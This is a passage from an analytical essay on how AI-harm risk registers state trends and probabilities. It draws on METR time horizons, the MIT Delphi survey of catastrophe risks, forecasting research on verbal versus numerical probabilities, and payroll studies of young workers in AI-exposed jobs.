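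A fall in trust would not necessarily be a harm. The row concerns whether AI has made people worse at telling true claims from false ones. If AI has filled social media with convincing fakes, people who trust social media less than before are judging it better. According to Pew Research Center, 38% of Americans had at least some trust in information from social media in 2026, compared with 34% in 2016. If fakes have multiplied over that time, steady trust in social media may be more worrying than the decline in trust in national news. To settle the question, researchers would have to ask similar groups of people, year after year, to sort true reports from false ones.

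An entry that kept to the evidence might read "US trust in news: 32% in 2023, 33% in 2026 (Gallup); effect of AI unknown". Its Trend cell would be "No clear change since 2023", or "Not measured" if the cell was meant to describe people's ability to recognise false claims.

### METR's time horizons

Capability is the one area where "accelerating" has good support. METR's time horizon is probably the best-known measure of how quickly AI systems are improving. METR gives a model a set of tasks, mostly in software and research, and records or estimates how long each takes a skilled person. Models tend to succeed at short tasks and fail at long ones. METR fits a curve to the results, and the horizon is the task length at which the model's chance of success is 50%. A two-hour horizon means the model completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. It does not mean the model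 can work unattended for two hours, and the model may finish much faster than a person would.

In January 2026, METR (2026) published new estimates based on a larger set of tasks. The highest horizon was 320 minutes, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. METR summarises progress as a doubling time, and the result depends on which models it includes. The last two columns below show the annual growth for each doubling time and what the 320-minute horizon would become after another year at that rate.

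| Models included | Doubling time | Growth in a year | 320 minutes after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full series, from 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 37 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 93 hours |

All three rows use the same measurements, but the forecasts differ almost fivefold. A register could give only "doubling every three months" or only "doubling every six and a half months", and either would be a correct quotation of METR.

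The case for a late starting date is that AI developers have changed how they train models, so the pace in 2020 may be a poor guide to the pace now. However, a shorter period contains fewer models, so one unusual result can shift the line. *METR Time Horizons*, a LessWrong post, points out that METR's first suggestion of a faster pace in 2024 rested on six data points. METR gives a range of 107 to 161 days around its estimate for the period since 2023, but no range for the period since 2024.

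Later data support a faster pace since 2023. Poleg, a writer who keeps a dashboard of technology trends, reports that METR's fit for 26 models up to April 2026 gives a doubling time of about 188 days for the full series and 129 days since 2023. The full series includes the recent models, so the gap between recent and earlier progress is wider than those two numbers suggest. The label "accelerating" would be fair for this capability, even in the stricter sense of a rising growth rate, as long as the row included the measure and both periods.

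The choice of tasks also affects the trend. On METR's earlier set of 170 tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. On the new set of 228, it is 131 days, though the models are largely the same. On the old set, the estimated horizon rose from 8.5 minutes for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 to 138 minutes for GPT-5, a 16-fold increase. On the new set, it rose from 3.6 to 214 minutes, a 59-fold increase. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, but considers them an improvement overall.

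METR handled this change well. It re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, including old ones, so that readers could compare models on the same tasks. It could not do this for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and the full series still uses their earlier estimates. Someone who changes a scale or definition in a risk register should likewise rate the old entries again or mark the break in the series.

### The ceiling of the test

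A test stops being informative about a model that passes nearly all of it. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that the tasks used to estimate the original horizons mostly took people eight hours or less, so METR has to build longer ones. The January set has 31 tasks of at least eight hours, up from 14, but METR measured how long people took on only five of them. The times for the other 26 are estimates.

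The uncertainty at the top is therefore large. The range for Claude Opus 4.5 is 170 to 729 minutes, and on the old tasks it was 110 to 1,268. If the next model's true horizon were 640 minutes, twice the central estimate for Opus 4.5, it would still fall within the older model's range. Results near the ceiling depend on a handful of long tasks, so a few lucky or unlucky attempts could look like a surge or a slowdown. A register's author who sees the line flatten there should first check whether the test has run out of difficult tasks.

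### Why a capability trend is not a harm trend

A time horizon is also weak evidence of how much harm AI is doing, because METR's tasks measure skill at technical work, and harm depends on who uses that skill, for what purpose and against which defences.

A smooth rise in capability can leave one harm almost unchanged and make another practical for the first time. For example, a model's time horizon might rise from four hours to eight. If crimes resemble METR's tasks, the model could already complete a crime that requires 20 minutes of skilled work most of the time, so the improvement would make little difference to that crime. But on a crime that requires six hours, the model would go from failing more than half the time to succeeding more than half the time.

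Greater capability can also reduce harm. A model that makes fewer programming mistakes causes fewer accidental failures, and defenders can use it to find weaknesses in their own systems. The opposite happened in the Hugging Face breach, where more capable agents did damage that earlier ones probably could not have done. The larger effect may differ from row to row, so a doubling time of 89 days cannot fill the Trend cell for fraud, job losses or dependency. It belongs in a row about capability, or in the evidence for a forecast that also explains how the capability would lead to harm.

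### Ratings that change when the risk may not have

Readers can also infer a trend by comparing the ratings in two editions of a register. The UK government raised the impact of "water infrastructure failure or loss of drinking water" to level 5, catastrophic, in its 2026 National Risk Register. It explains that further analysis showed much more significant effects on essential services than it had expected. On that account, the rating rose because the earlier edition had underestimated the danger, which was presumably about as great before.

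The government says that changes between editions can occur because the risks have changed, because its understanding of them has improved, or because its efforts to prevent and prepare for them have had an effect. A reader needs to know which reason applies. If a rating rose because of better analysis, the right response may be to correct old plans that relied on the lower rating. If it rose because the danger is increasing, those plans may have been adequate when officials wrote them, and the rating may well rise again in the next edition.

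New rows can mislead in the same way. The 2026 edition added an entry for a cyber attack on water infrastructure, based on what the government learned from reported attacks on the sector, and another for "digital resilience failure", based on lessons from the worldwide IT outage of July 2024. A count of the technology rows in successive editions would show an increase, even though both dangers existed before they were added.

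A register can prevent most of this confusion by recording why each rating changed and, where the reason is new knowledge, what the previous rating would have been with that knowledge. For the water risk, the note might be "Raised after new analysis; the previous rating should also have been 5". METR does the equivalent when it runs old models on its new tasks.

Changes in expert opinion are an even less direct measure of changes in harm. The World Economic Forum surveys experts and leaders about 33 global risks and ranks them by expected severity. In the 2026 report, "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" is 30th for the next two years and 5th for the next ten. The forum calls this the largest upward shift of any risk, but the 25-place difference is between two time horizons in the same survey, not between one year's survey and the next. The respondents expect AI to matter much more in the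 2030s than in the next two years, relative to the other risks. This forecast does not show whether their concern has grown.

The same report does include real changes between years. Geoeconomic confrontation, which covers sanctions, tariffs and similar measures, rose eight places to first on the two-year list. But a rank depends on every other item in the list, so a risk can climb eight places because respondents worry more about it or because they worry less about eight others. Comparing the average severity scores for both years would show which happened.

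Survey respondents may know a great deal, and a shift in their views can be an early sign of a real change. But they also read the news, including reports about incident counts and other people's rankings, so a register that cites their growing concern as evidence of growing harm might be counting the same few incidents twice.

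## False precision and its opposite, vagueness

A register that records expert opinion has to choose how exactly to state it. False precision means stating a rating more exactly than its evidence supports. Writing "a 21.5% risk", for example, implies that somebody can tell it apart from a 20% risk. Many authors try to avoid false precision by using words instead, but a phrase like "a serious risk" is so vague that it can leave readers even less sure what the author meant.

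### Precision, error, bias and belief

Whether a statement is falsely precise depends on its evidence, not on whether it turns out to be true. Suppose a register entry reads "12,437 people in one city have lost their jobs to AI." The author surveyed 300 adults, found that 8 had lost a job to AI, and scaled that share up to the city's 466,400 adults. That result is compatible with anything from about 6,000 to 24,000 people. If a full count later found 12,450, the entry would be almost exactly right, but it would still be falsely precise, because the survey could only have come that close by luck.

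Error is the difference between the entry and the true figure. Here the error is 13 jobs. Bias is a tendency to err in one direction. If the author had surveyed people outside a job centre, the estimate would probably have been too high. Surveying 30,000 people there would narrow the margin of error but would not remove the bias.

An honest subjective probability expresses how strongly someone believes something. A forecaster who gives a 17% chance that a new AI law will pass this year means that she would take a bet at slightly better odds and refuse one at slightly worse odds. Others can check her calibration over many forecasts by seeing whether events she gives a 17% chance happen about 17% of the time. Her figure is falsely precise if she would just as readily have said 10% or 30%, or if someone else presents it as a measured frequency.

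### Two entries in the specimen

The specimen page's entry for bioweapons uplift, the extent to which AI makes biological weapons easier to build, is "60-80% to threshold". The entry gives no unit for the threshold, so no finding could show that it was wrong, although the range makes it look cautious. It could mean that a model has closed 60% to 80% of the gap between a beginner and an expert, that it gets that share of the marks it needs on a biology exam, or that it has a 60% to 80% chance of crossing some line.

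Adding a unit would make the problem visible. Suppose the threshold is a doubling of beginners' success rate, so that no effect counts as 0% and a doubling as 100%. The more favourable estimate from the Boston laboratory trial is that language models multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, which would put mid-2025 models 42% of the way to the threshold. The interval around that estimate, 0.74 to 2.62, would run from −26% (a reduction in success) to 162%. This range, from a careful randomised trial, is more than nine times as wide as the specimen's.

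The page also gives year-by-year probabilities for misaligned superintelligence (AI far more capable than people, with goals that conflict with theirs) alongside a confidence of "Very Low". Giving a probability for each year is a much more detailed claim than giving one for the whole period. For example, an author who wrote 10% by 2031 and 13% by 2032 (invented figures) would be claiming a 3% chance that misaligned superintelligence arrives in 2032. Someone with very low confidence in the total can hardly know how it divides between the years.

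The "Very Low" label is a fair warning, but it doesn't change the numbers, and anyone can copy them without it. The IPCC's rules reserve probabilities for findings with high confidence, so an author following those rules would have left the numbers out.

### The MIT Delphi study

A survey led by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland produced its numbers much more carefully. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate 24 risks for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

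The experts rated severity only for risks they claimed relevant knowledge of, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, they distributed 100 points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. This avoids one of Cox's objections to risk matrices, because an expert can give most of the points to minor harm and a few to catastrophe instead of choosing one severity.

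The experts did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations continue their existing practices and add no safeguards specific to AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. A catastrophe means more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in losses, or a comparable harm in one of several other areas, such as privacy or democratic norms.

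These are the five risks with the highest mean severity under business as usual.

| Risk | Mean severity, out of 5 | Mean probability of catastrophe | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% |
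| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9% to 18.1% |

In that scenario, the panel's mean probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With pragmatic mitigations, it fell from 21.5% to 12% for dangerous capabilities and to 7% for competitive dynamics. Five risks stayed above 10%, and all 24 stayed at 5% or more. Saeri and colleagues kept the description of the mitigations short to avoid steering the answers, and acknowledge that different experts may have imagined different policies. The fall for dangerous capabilities therefore does not estimate the effect of any particular law.

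They also acknowledge the limits of the panel. Its members know about AI risks but have no track record as forecasters, and earlier research found that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do. People who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried, and 79% of the panel came from Europe or North America. The results agree with estimates from forecasting platforms only "within an order of magnitude", so a panel estimate of 20% could correspond to a platform estimate as low as 2%.

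The answer format may also have raised the figures. An expert with no view who split the 100 points equally would have given 20 to catastrophe, close to the highest mean in the study. It is hard to know how many experts were drawn towards an equal split, but the effect would be largest for the least likely catastrophes, for which even a few points are too many. This is a reason to be especially cautious about the 5% floor.

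### What the intervals describe

The 95% intervals show how precisely the survey measured the panel's average opinion. Saeri and colleagues calculated them by bootstrapping, in which a computer repeatedly draws a new panel at random from the experts' answers, allowing repeats, and recalculates the mean. The range from 16.9% to 26.4% covers the middle 95% of these means. It is not a range for the real chance of a catastrophe, and Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as summaries of expert belief rather than "calibrated real-world frequencies".

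If 12,000 similar experts had rated dangerous capabilities instead of about 120, the interval would have been about a tenth as wide, perhaps 21.0% to 22.0%. The extra ratings would have added no new evidence about AI, and any mistaken assumption the experts shared would still bias the estimate just as much.

The intervals also roughly show how much the experts disagreed. If all 120 people who claimed expertise in dangerous capabilities rated it, an interval of that width implies a standard deviation (a measure of how far individual answers lie from the mean) of about 26 percentage points. Since no answer can be below zero, answers this scattered around a mean of 21.5% must include many low ones and some very high ones. For example, if three-quarters of a panel said 8% and a quarter said 62%, the mean would be 21.5% even though no member gave that answer.

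The ranking of the top five is also fragile. Their mean severities differ by at most 0.05 on a five-point scale, and calculating those means assumes that the ordinal levels are equally spaced. Ranking by the probability of catastrophe instead moves competitive dynamics from joint first to fourth, but all five intervals for that probability include 17.5%.

Two risks can still differ when their intervals overlap, so comparing them requires an interval for the difference between them. A rough calculation, treating the raters of each risk as separate groups, puts dangerous capabilities 0.5 points above weapons and cyberattacks, with an interval from about −7 to 8, so the order of those two is unknown. The same calculation puts dangerous capabilities 8.7 points above false information, with an interval from about 2 to 15, so the panel probably considered dangerous capabilities more likely to cause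 a catastrophe. These results support grouping the risks loosely, but not ranking them from first to fifth.

The count of 18 risks is also less reliable than it looks, because it depends on the threshold. Saeri and colleagues chose 10% as a convenient reference level and warn that small changes to the definitions of harm could move individual risks across it.

### The chance of at least one catastrophe

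Eighteen risks are rated at 10% or more. If those 18 are each at exactly 10%, six others are at 5%, and all are independent, the chance that none leads to catastrophe in five years is 0.9^18 × 0.95^6, or about 11%, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 89%.

The risks are not independent, and some of them describe the same event. Suppose a company rushes out a model to beat a rival, no regulator stops it, and a terrorist uses it to design a virus that kills two million people. That catastrophe would fall under four of the risks: competitive dynamics, governance failure, dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks. GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), the study's press release, therefore warns against combining the figures into one. The researchers did not ask the experts for an overall probability.

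The panel's 24 published probabilities are consistent with any chance of at least one catastrophe from 21.5% to 100%, depending on how much the risks overlap. The lower limit is the panel's figure for dangerous capabilities alone. There is no upper limit below 100% because the 24 probabilities add up to well over 100%.

Even the lower limit is strikingly high for a five-year period. These experts may be extremely worried, or asking about 24 risks one at a time may inflate their answers. If the researchers had also asked for one overall probability, readers could have compared it with the separate estimates.

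### A million deaths or $100 billion

The meaning of the experts' 21.5% estimate depends on the severity rubric, the table that defines each level of harm. Three of its levels include limits for both deaths and financial losses.

| Level | Deaths | Financial loss | Loss per death at the lower limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial | 1 to 99 | $1 million to $100 million | $1 million |
| Severe | 100 to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion | $1 million |
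| Catastrophic | More than 1 million | $100 billion or more | $100,000 |

The catastrophic level pairs a million deaths with a loss of $100 billion, or $100,000 a death. The ratio is $1 million a death at the two levels below, and about £2 million a death at the top level of UKHSA's scale.

MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, says it told experts who foresaw several types of harm to use the highest level that applied. A financial crisis that cost $100 billion and killed nobody would therefore count as a catastrophe. The experts gave one probability for the whole level, so nobody can tell how much of the 21.5% refers to mass death and how much to financial loss.

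Saeri and colleagues raised the financial limit from $10 billion after a pilot test because some risks already cause more damage than that every year. The change left a gap, since a loss of $50 billion is now too large for "severe" and too small for "catastrophic". They also concede that the non-financial definitions may not match, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

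Another ambiguity is whether to add up losses over time. Experts estimated how likely each level of harm was "to occur" from a risk over five years, which could refer to a single disaster or to the total. One expert argued that modest measures would struggle to keep the cost of discriminatory AI decisions below $20 billion a year. At that rate, losses would reach $100 billion in five years without any single event that most people would call a catastrophe. Two experts who expected the same future could therefore give very different probabilities if one added up the yearly losses and the other considered only a sudden disaster.

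News reports left out most of these details. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) opens with a one-in-five chance of AI gaining dangerous weapons capabilities or causing harm that "could kill millions", although an outcome could count as a catastrophe in the study without killing anyone. The headline of International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026) continues "One In Five Think", which presents an average probability as a share of the experts. If every expert had given a probability of 21.5%, all of them would have thought a catastrophe possible.

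MIT is not entirely consistent. *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, its summary for general readers, says in a heading that 18 risks "carry" a probability of at least 10%, as though this were a property of the risks and not of the panel's beliefs. It also argues that most established risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. That argument doesn't need an exact figure. A 2% chance that a technology will kill a million people would presumably be intolerable too, so the case for stronger safeguards could hold even if the panel's estimates were five times too high. The case would be weaker if most of the probability referred to financial losses rather than deaths.

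### Words are not safer

If the numbers were replaced with a statement that experts consider several catastrophes "a serious possibility", readers could infer very different odds. *Words of Estimative Probability*, a 1964 essay by Sherman Kent, who helped to run the CIA's estimates office, describes such a misunderstanding. A 1951 American intelligence estimate had called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". When a State Department official asked what this meant, Kent said he had in mind odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was startled, because he and his colleagues had assumed much lower odds.

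Kent then asked the members of the board that had approved the estimate what odds each had meant. Their answers ranged from 20:80 to 80:20. They had approved the same wording while disagreeing about the risk, and would not have found out if nobody had asked for a number. The same could happen to a panel that approved "Partially active" or "severe" in a register of AI harms.

Kent's story is an anecdote, but psychologists have since tested the problem on a large scale. In a 2014 paper, *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, David Budescu and colleagues reported showing sentences from an IPCC report to more than 10,000 people in 24 countries, in 17 languages. The sentences used terms such as "very likely" and "unlikely", and participants estimated the probability each term was meant to convey. One group could consult the IPCC's table of definitions, while another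 saw the numerical range next to the term in the sentence.

People who had only the words and the separate table tended to give answers closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, underestimating "very likely" and overestimating "very unlikely". Putting the numerical range in the sentence brought answers closer to the IPCC's definitions and made the terms easier to tell apart. The pattern was much the same across countries and languages. Many answers still fell outside the official ranges even when the numbers were printed beside the words.

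A key at the bottom of a register's page is therefore not enough, and writing "likely (66% to 100%)" in the cell will probably work better. Readers' tendency to interpret such terms as closer to 50% than the author meant matters most for rare disasters. If a reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 30% when the author meant 2%, the reader's estimate of the expected loss will be fifteen times the author's.

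### What rounding loses

Words might still be the better choice if numerical judgements contained no more information than words do. Jeffrey Friedman, Joshua Baker, Barbara Mellers and colleagues tested this in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), using 888,328 forecasts from a tournament in which volunteers estimated the chances of political events around the world. They rounded the forecasts into coarse categories like those that intelligence agencies attach to words, then compared the accuracy of the rounded and original versions.

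Rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate, and the most skilled forecasters lost the most accuracy. Extreme probabilities and questions about the very near future did not fully explain the loss. If the finer distinctions had been noise, rounding them away would have made no difference on average, or might even have helped.

Grouping forecasts into broad bands can make them less accurate. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster rates 100 risks at 6% and another 100 at 24%, and 6 of the first group and 24 of the second happen. Her score is 0.1194. If an editor puts all 200 in the UK register's 5% to 25% band and treats them as 15%, the score worsens to 0.1275.

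The score gets only about 7% worse, but the editor has erased a fourfold difference in probability. A department able to prepare for only half of these risks would no longer know which half to choose. By contrast, rounding the MIT panel's 21.5% to 20% would add only about 0.0002 to the expected score, even if 21.5% were exactly right. A register can therefore drop unusable decimals without resorting to broad categories. Small probabilities need finer rounding, as in the UK register's narrow lower bands.

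The tournament's questions had definite answers within a fairly short time, so forecasters could see their mistakes and learn from them. Nobody has been able to do that for AI catastrophes such as a permanent loss of control. The result is good evidence for putting numbers on questions such as whether reported losses from cloned-voice fraud will exceed £100 million next year, but weaker evidence that anyone can distinguish a 3% from a 6% chance of catastrophe by 2030.

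### The argument against numbers

The case for using words in AI registers usually comes down to four premises:

1. Nobody can measure the probability of a new kind of AI harm, because there are no past cases to count.
2. A probability that nobody has measured contains no more information than a word such as "unlikely".
3. Readers treat numbers as more exact than they are.
4. Readers do not misinterpret words in a comparably harmful way.

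If all four claims were true, a register would do better to use words than numbers. The claim that there are no past cases is true of superintelligence and largely true of AI-assisted pandemics, but there have been many cases of fraud and software failure. Readers do tend to treat numbers as more exact than they are, as the coverage of the MIT study suggests.

In the forecasting tournament, rounding the forecasters' judgements lost information, even though they mostly had no frequencies to rely on either. The claim that unmeasured probabilities add nothing is therefore false for the kinds of question they were asked. Nobody has shown whether it holds for unprecedented catastrophes.

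Even if we accept that claim for catastrophes, the argument fails because its premise about words is false. Kent's colleagues and Budescu's participants badly misinterpreted words without noticing. Others can correct a reader who mistakes "21.5%" for a measurement, but if one reader takes "serious possibility" to mean 20% and another takes it to mean 80%, no one can correct either of them until the author supplies a number.

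Vague wording also protects authors from being proved wrong. If a register says AI "could" cause mass unemployment by 2030, no outcome will contradict it. If it gives a 15% chance instead, readers can judge that forecast along with the author's others. Authors probably use words instead of numbers partly for this protection, which is a bad reason for readers to prefer words.

When the author has no basis for estimating a probability, "not estimated" is a better entry than a number.

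### Ranges, stated confidence and reported disagreement

The most familiar way to show a number's weakness is to give a range, such as "5% to 30%" instead of "17%". A range helps only if the author explains what it covers, because the same panel can produce a narrow range for its average opinion and a very wide one for its members' individual opinions. People also tend to make their ranges too narrow, so a range can be falsely precise too, as the specimen's "60-80%" is. A range wide enough to be safe, such as 1% to 90%, may be honest but will not help anyone choose between two courses of action.

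Stated confidence shows how much a number is likely to change. Suppose a register gives a 10% chance that the next update will take a chatbot offline, because 20 of the last 200 did so. It also gives a 10% chance of an unprecedented disaster, based on the author's intuition. One more failed update would raise the chatbot figure only to 10.4%, but a single surprising experiment might raise the disaster figure to 30%. Labelling the chatbot figure "high confidence" and the disaster figure "low confidence" would show readers this difference, which the identical percentages hide.

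However, confidence labels are words too, and one author's "low" may be another's "medium". Authors can also use them to excuse printing any figure, as with the specimen's yearly probabilities. A label is only a disclaimer if the author would print the same digits with any other label. A label of "Very Low" should lead the author to change the number beside it, for instance by replacing a series of yearly figures with one broad range for the decade.

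Reporting disagreement means publishing the spread of the experts' answers as well as the average. For dangerous capabilities, a register could give the median and the range containing the middle half of the answers. Readers would then see whether 21.5% was a common answer or the average of a split between experts who expect almost no danger and experts who expect a great deal. MIT has released the study's data, which makes this possible.

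Experts who have read the same papers may agree and all be wrong, so the spread of their answers does not measure uncertainty about the world. In a Delphi study, comparing the first round with the last would show how far the answers converged, but not whether people changed their answers because they heard a good reason or because they disliked standing out.

Some disagreements are about values rather than probabilities. Saeri and colleagues also asked experts who is responsible for addressing each risk, and conclude that the experts' differences were mostly about values. Two people can agree on exactly how a data-centre company contributed to a harm but disagree about whether it should pay. Averaging their ratings of "2" and "4" gives a "3" that neither holds, and further evidence would not bring them closer. A register would do better to describe each position in a sentence.

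## What makes a rating informative, with one row rebuilt

A rating is informative only if it would probably have been different if the facts had been different. If an author would have written "Active" whether or not a harm was occurring, readers learn nothing from the word, even if it is neither vague nor falsely precise.

The likelihood ratio measures how informative a rating is. It is the probability that an author gives the rating when the harm is real, divided by the probability that the author gives it when the harm is not real. By Bayes' rule, readers can multiply their prior odds that the harm is real by this ratio to get their updated odds, so a ratio of 1 means the rating is uninformative.

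Suppose a lenient author marks 95% of real harms "Active", but also 80% of harms that are not occurring. The ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.19. A reader who thought the harm was 50% likely to be real started with odds of 1 to 1. An "Active" rating raises those odds to 1.19 to 1, a probability of about 54%. The same rating from a stricter author would raise the probability much more.

| | Lenient author | Strict author |
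|---|---|---|
| Share of real harms marked "Active" | 95% | 70% |
| Share of unreal harms marked "Active" | 80% | 7% |
| Likelihood ratio of "Active" | 1.19 | 10 |
| A 50% belief after reading "Active" | 54% | 91% |
| A 50% belief after reading anything else | 20% | 24% |

The strict author overlooks more real harms, but a reader learns far more from that author's "Active" rating. The lenient author's ratings are informative only in the few rows not rated "Active".

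### Eleven "Active" risks out of thirteen

The specimen page lists 13 current risks and marks 11 of them "Active", one "Partially active" and one "Beginning". All four entries in the Trend column describe an increase, but each uses a different word and the page defines none of them, so a reader can't tell which risk is supposed to be rising fastest.

All these ratings could be correct, but nobody knows how readily the author would have given different ones. Because more people use AI each year, an author who was thinking of exposure would rate Trend as upward in every row, without needing to look at the harm itself.

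The page calls these tables "Current Risks", so they were meant to list risks that are already active, and a Status column that mostly repeats the heading is arguably redundant rather than wrong. The page also treats some risks, such as misaligned superintelligence, as lying in the future, so its author did not consider every risk active. A risk's presence in the table could therefore be informative, for example if the author considered 40 candidates and kept the 13 that met a stated test. Without the test or the rejected candidates, readers cannot judge how strict the selection was. This argument doesn't apply to the Trend column, since a current risk can be shrinking.

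Calculating the specimen's actual likelihood ratio would require an independent list of which harms are real. But someone could measure how often a rater marks unreal harms "Active" by mixing 20 well-documented harms with 20 invented ones, removing any clues about which is which, and asking the rater for the status of each. Language models wrote the wiki, so this test would take an afternoon. If the model called 16 of the invented harms "Active", it would match the lenient author in the table above.

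### Agreement between raters

Another check is to have two raters work independently. If they often disagree, their ratings depend heavily on who gave them.

Little is known about how well raters of AI harm agree. The comparisons mentioned earlier, among the AI Incident Database's curators and between experts and the MIT AI Risk Initiative's language model, covered only the severity of single incidents. The severity of one incident is probably easier to rate than the status or trend of a whole category of harm.

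Raw percentages of agreement can also be misleading when nearly every rating is the same. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, allows for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when the raters always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance. Suppose two people rate the specimen's 13 risks, and each marks 11 "Active" and 2 "Not active". If they have one inactive risk in common, they agree on 11 of the 13 risks, or 85%. But if both had assigned their ratings at random, they would have agreed on about 74% of the risks on average ((11/13)² + (2/13)²). Kappa is therefore only (0.846 − 0.740) ÷ (1 − 0.740), or about 0.41. If they had no inactive risks in common, they would still agree on 69% of the list, but kappa would be −0.18, which is worse than chance.

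For ordinal ratings, such as impact from 1 to 5, weighted kappa counts a disagreement between 3 and 4 as less serious than one between 1 and 5. Neither weighted nor unweighted kappa measures accuracy, because experts and language models can all agree and still be wrong.

### "15% of customer service roles automated"

The specimen's row on economic displacement shows what an informative rating would need. It lists the status as "Beginning", the evidence as "15% of customer service roles automated", and the impact as "200M+ jobs at risk". Neither figure comes with a country or a date, or matches any of the labour-market research below.

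An "automated role" could mean a job that no longer exists or one in which software does part of the work. A call centre with 100 staff could have a chatbot answer 15% of its calls and still employ 100 people if the number of calls grew. Researchers have measured employment. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford University, presents payroll data in which employment of young customer service workers fell after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, while employment of older workers in the same occupation held steady or grew. A single percentage for the whole occupation would not show that difference.

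The figure "200M+ jobs at risk" counts only exposure to AI, which does not determine even the direction of the effect on employment. In Germany, the ifo Institute found that total employment grew by 1.8% from the third quarter of 2022 in the occupations most exposed to AI and fell by 6.4% in the least exposed, according to an Argentine news report, Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026). In the United States, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, found that employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4% between November 2022 and June 2026, compared with 6% for all occupations.

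### The 19% gap

The evidence is more worrying for a narrower claim: that AI has reduced the employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the US occupations most exposed to it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested for this with records from the payroll company ADP, covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month at a fixed set of firms. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do. (GPT-4 made those estimates, so this research also rests on a model's ratings. Five other measures of exposure gave similar results.)

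Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Since 0.89 ÷ 1.10 is about 0.81, young people's employment in the exposed jobs was about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three groups. Almost half of that gap comes from growth in the other groups, so 19% is not the share of jobs lost.

Experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap, which counts against explanations that would affect workers of all ages, such as a slump in demand. Employers have hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. The San Francisco Fed's *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure* describes a similar pattern, with fewer people moving into jobs from outside the workforce. "Displacement" is therefore a poor name for the harm. The victims are also impossible to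 identify, since a graduate who gets no reply to an application can't know whether AI was the reason.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap, although they come close in the title of their summary for general readers, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*. They acknowledge three weaknesses.

The first is education. Young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell about 18 percentage points behind that in the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation reduces the gap to 9 points, with a standard error large enough to allow anything from a shortfall of about 20 points to a gain of about 1. If young graduates are struggling for some other reason, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the adjusted figure is better. But AI may be good at what people learn from textbooks,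 in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's real effect.

Young people's employment in exposed occupations also moved unusually during the pandemic. It rose by 13 points relative to the least exposed occupations by mid-2020, then fell by 30. The first 13 points of that fall only reversed the earlier rise, but that rise was gone by late 2022, and the decline has continued for more than three years since.

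Finally, ADP's customers are not typical employers. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, the gap that opened between 2022 and 2024 was only 2 points (95% interval from a 5.5-point shortfall to a 1.1-point gain), while the comparable figure in the ADP data is 13 points. The two sources' figures are close for professional, information and financial services, and differ most for education, health and public administration.

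### Remote work as a rival explanation

Many of the jobs that a language model can help with can also be done from home. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.77 between exposure to language models and exposure to remote work. Software developers are near the top of both rankings and electricians near the bottom. Comparing occupations that are exposed to language models with those that are not therefore partly means comparing work that moved home during the pandemic with work that could not. Remote work might particularly harm beginners, who learn from colleagues and need supervision, because both are harder at a distance.

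To separate the two explanations, Lambert and Schindler used 243 million records of new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, for 2017 to 2025. When they considered AI exposure alone, an increase of one standard deviation went with a fall of 1.34 percentage points in the share of new hires who were junior. When they also included exposure to remote work, the figure for AI shrank to 0.41, while the figure for remote work fell only from 1.69 to 1.42. Employers that had advertised remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 also hired relatively fewer juniors afterwards than employers with similar exposure that had not.

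This matters because it weakens the 19% gap as evidence, even if nobody disputes the number. Suppose that such a gap is 80% likely if AI is reducing young people's employment and only 10% likely if it is not. The likelihood ratio is 8, and a 50% belief rises to 89%. If remote work makes the same gap 60% likely without any help from AI, the ratio is 1.3 and the belief rises only to 57%. (These probabilities are invented.)

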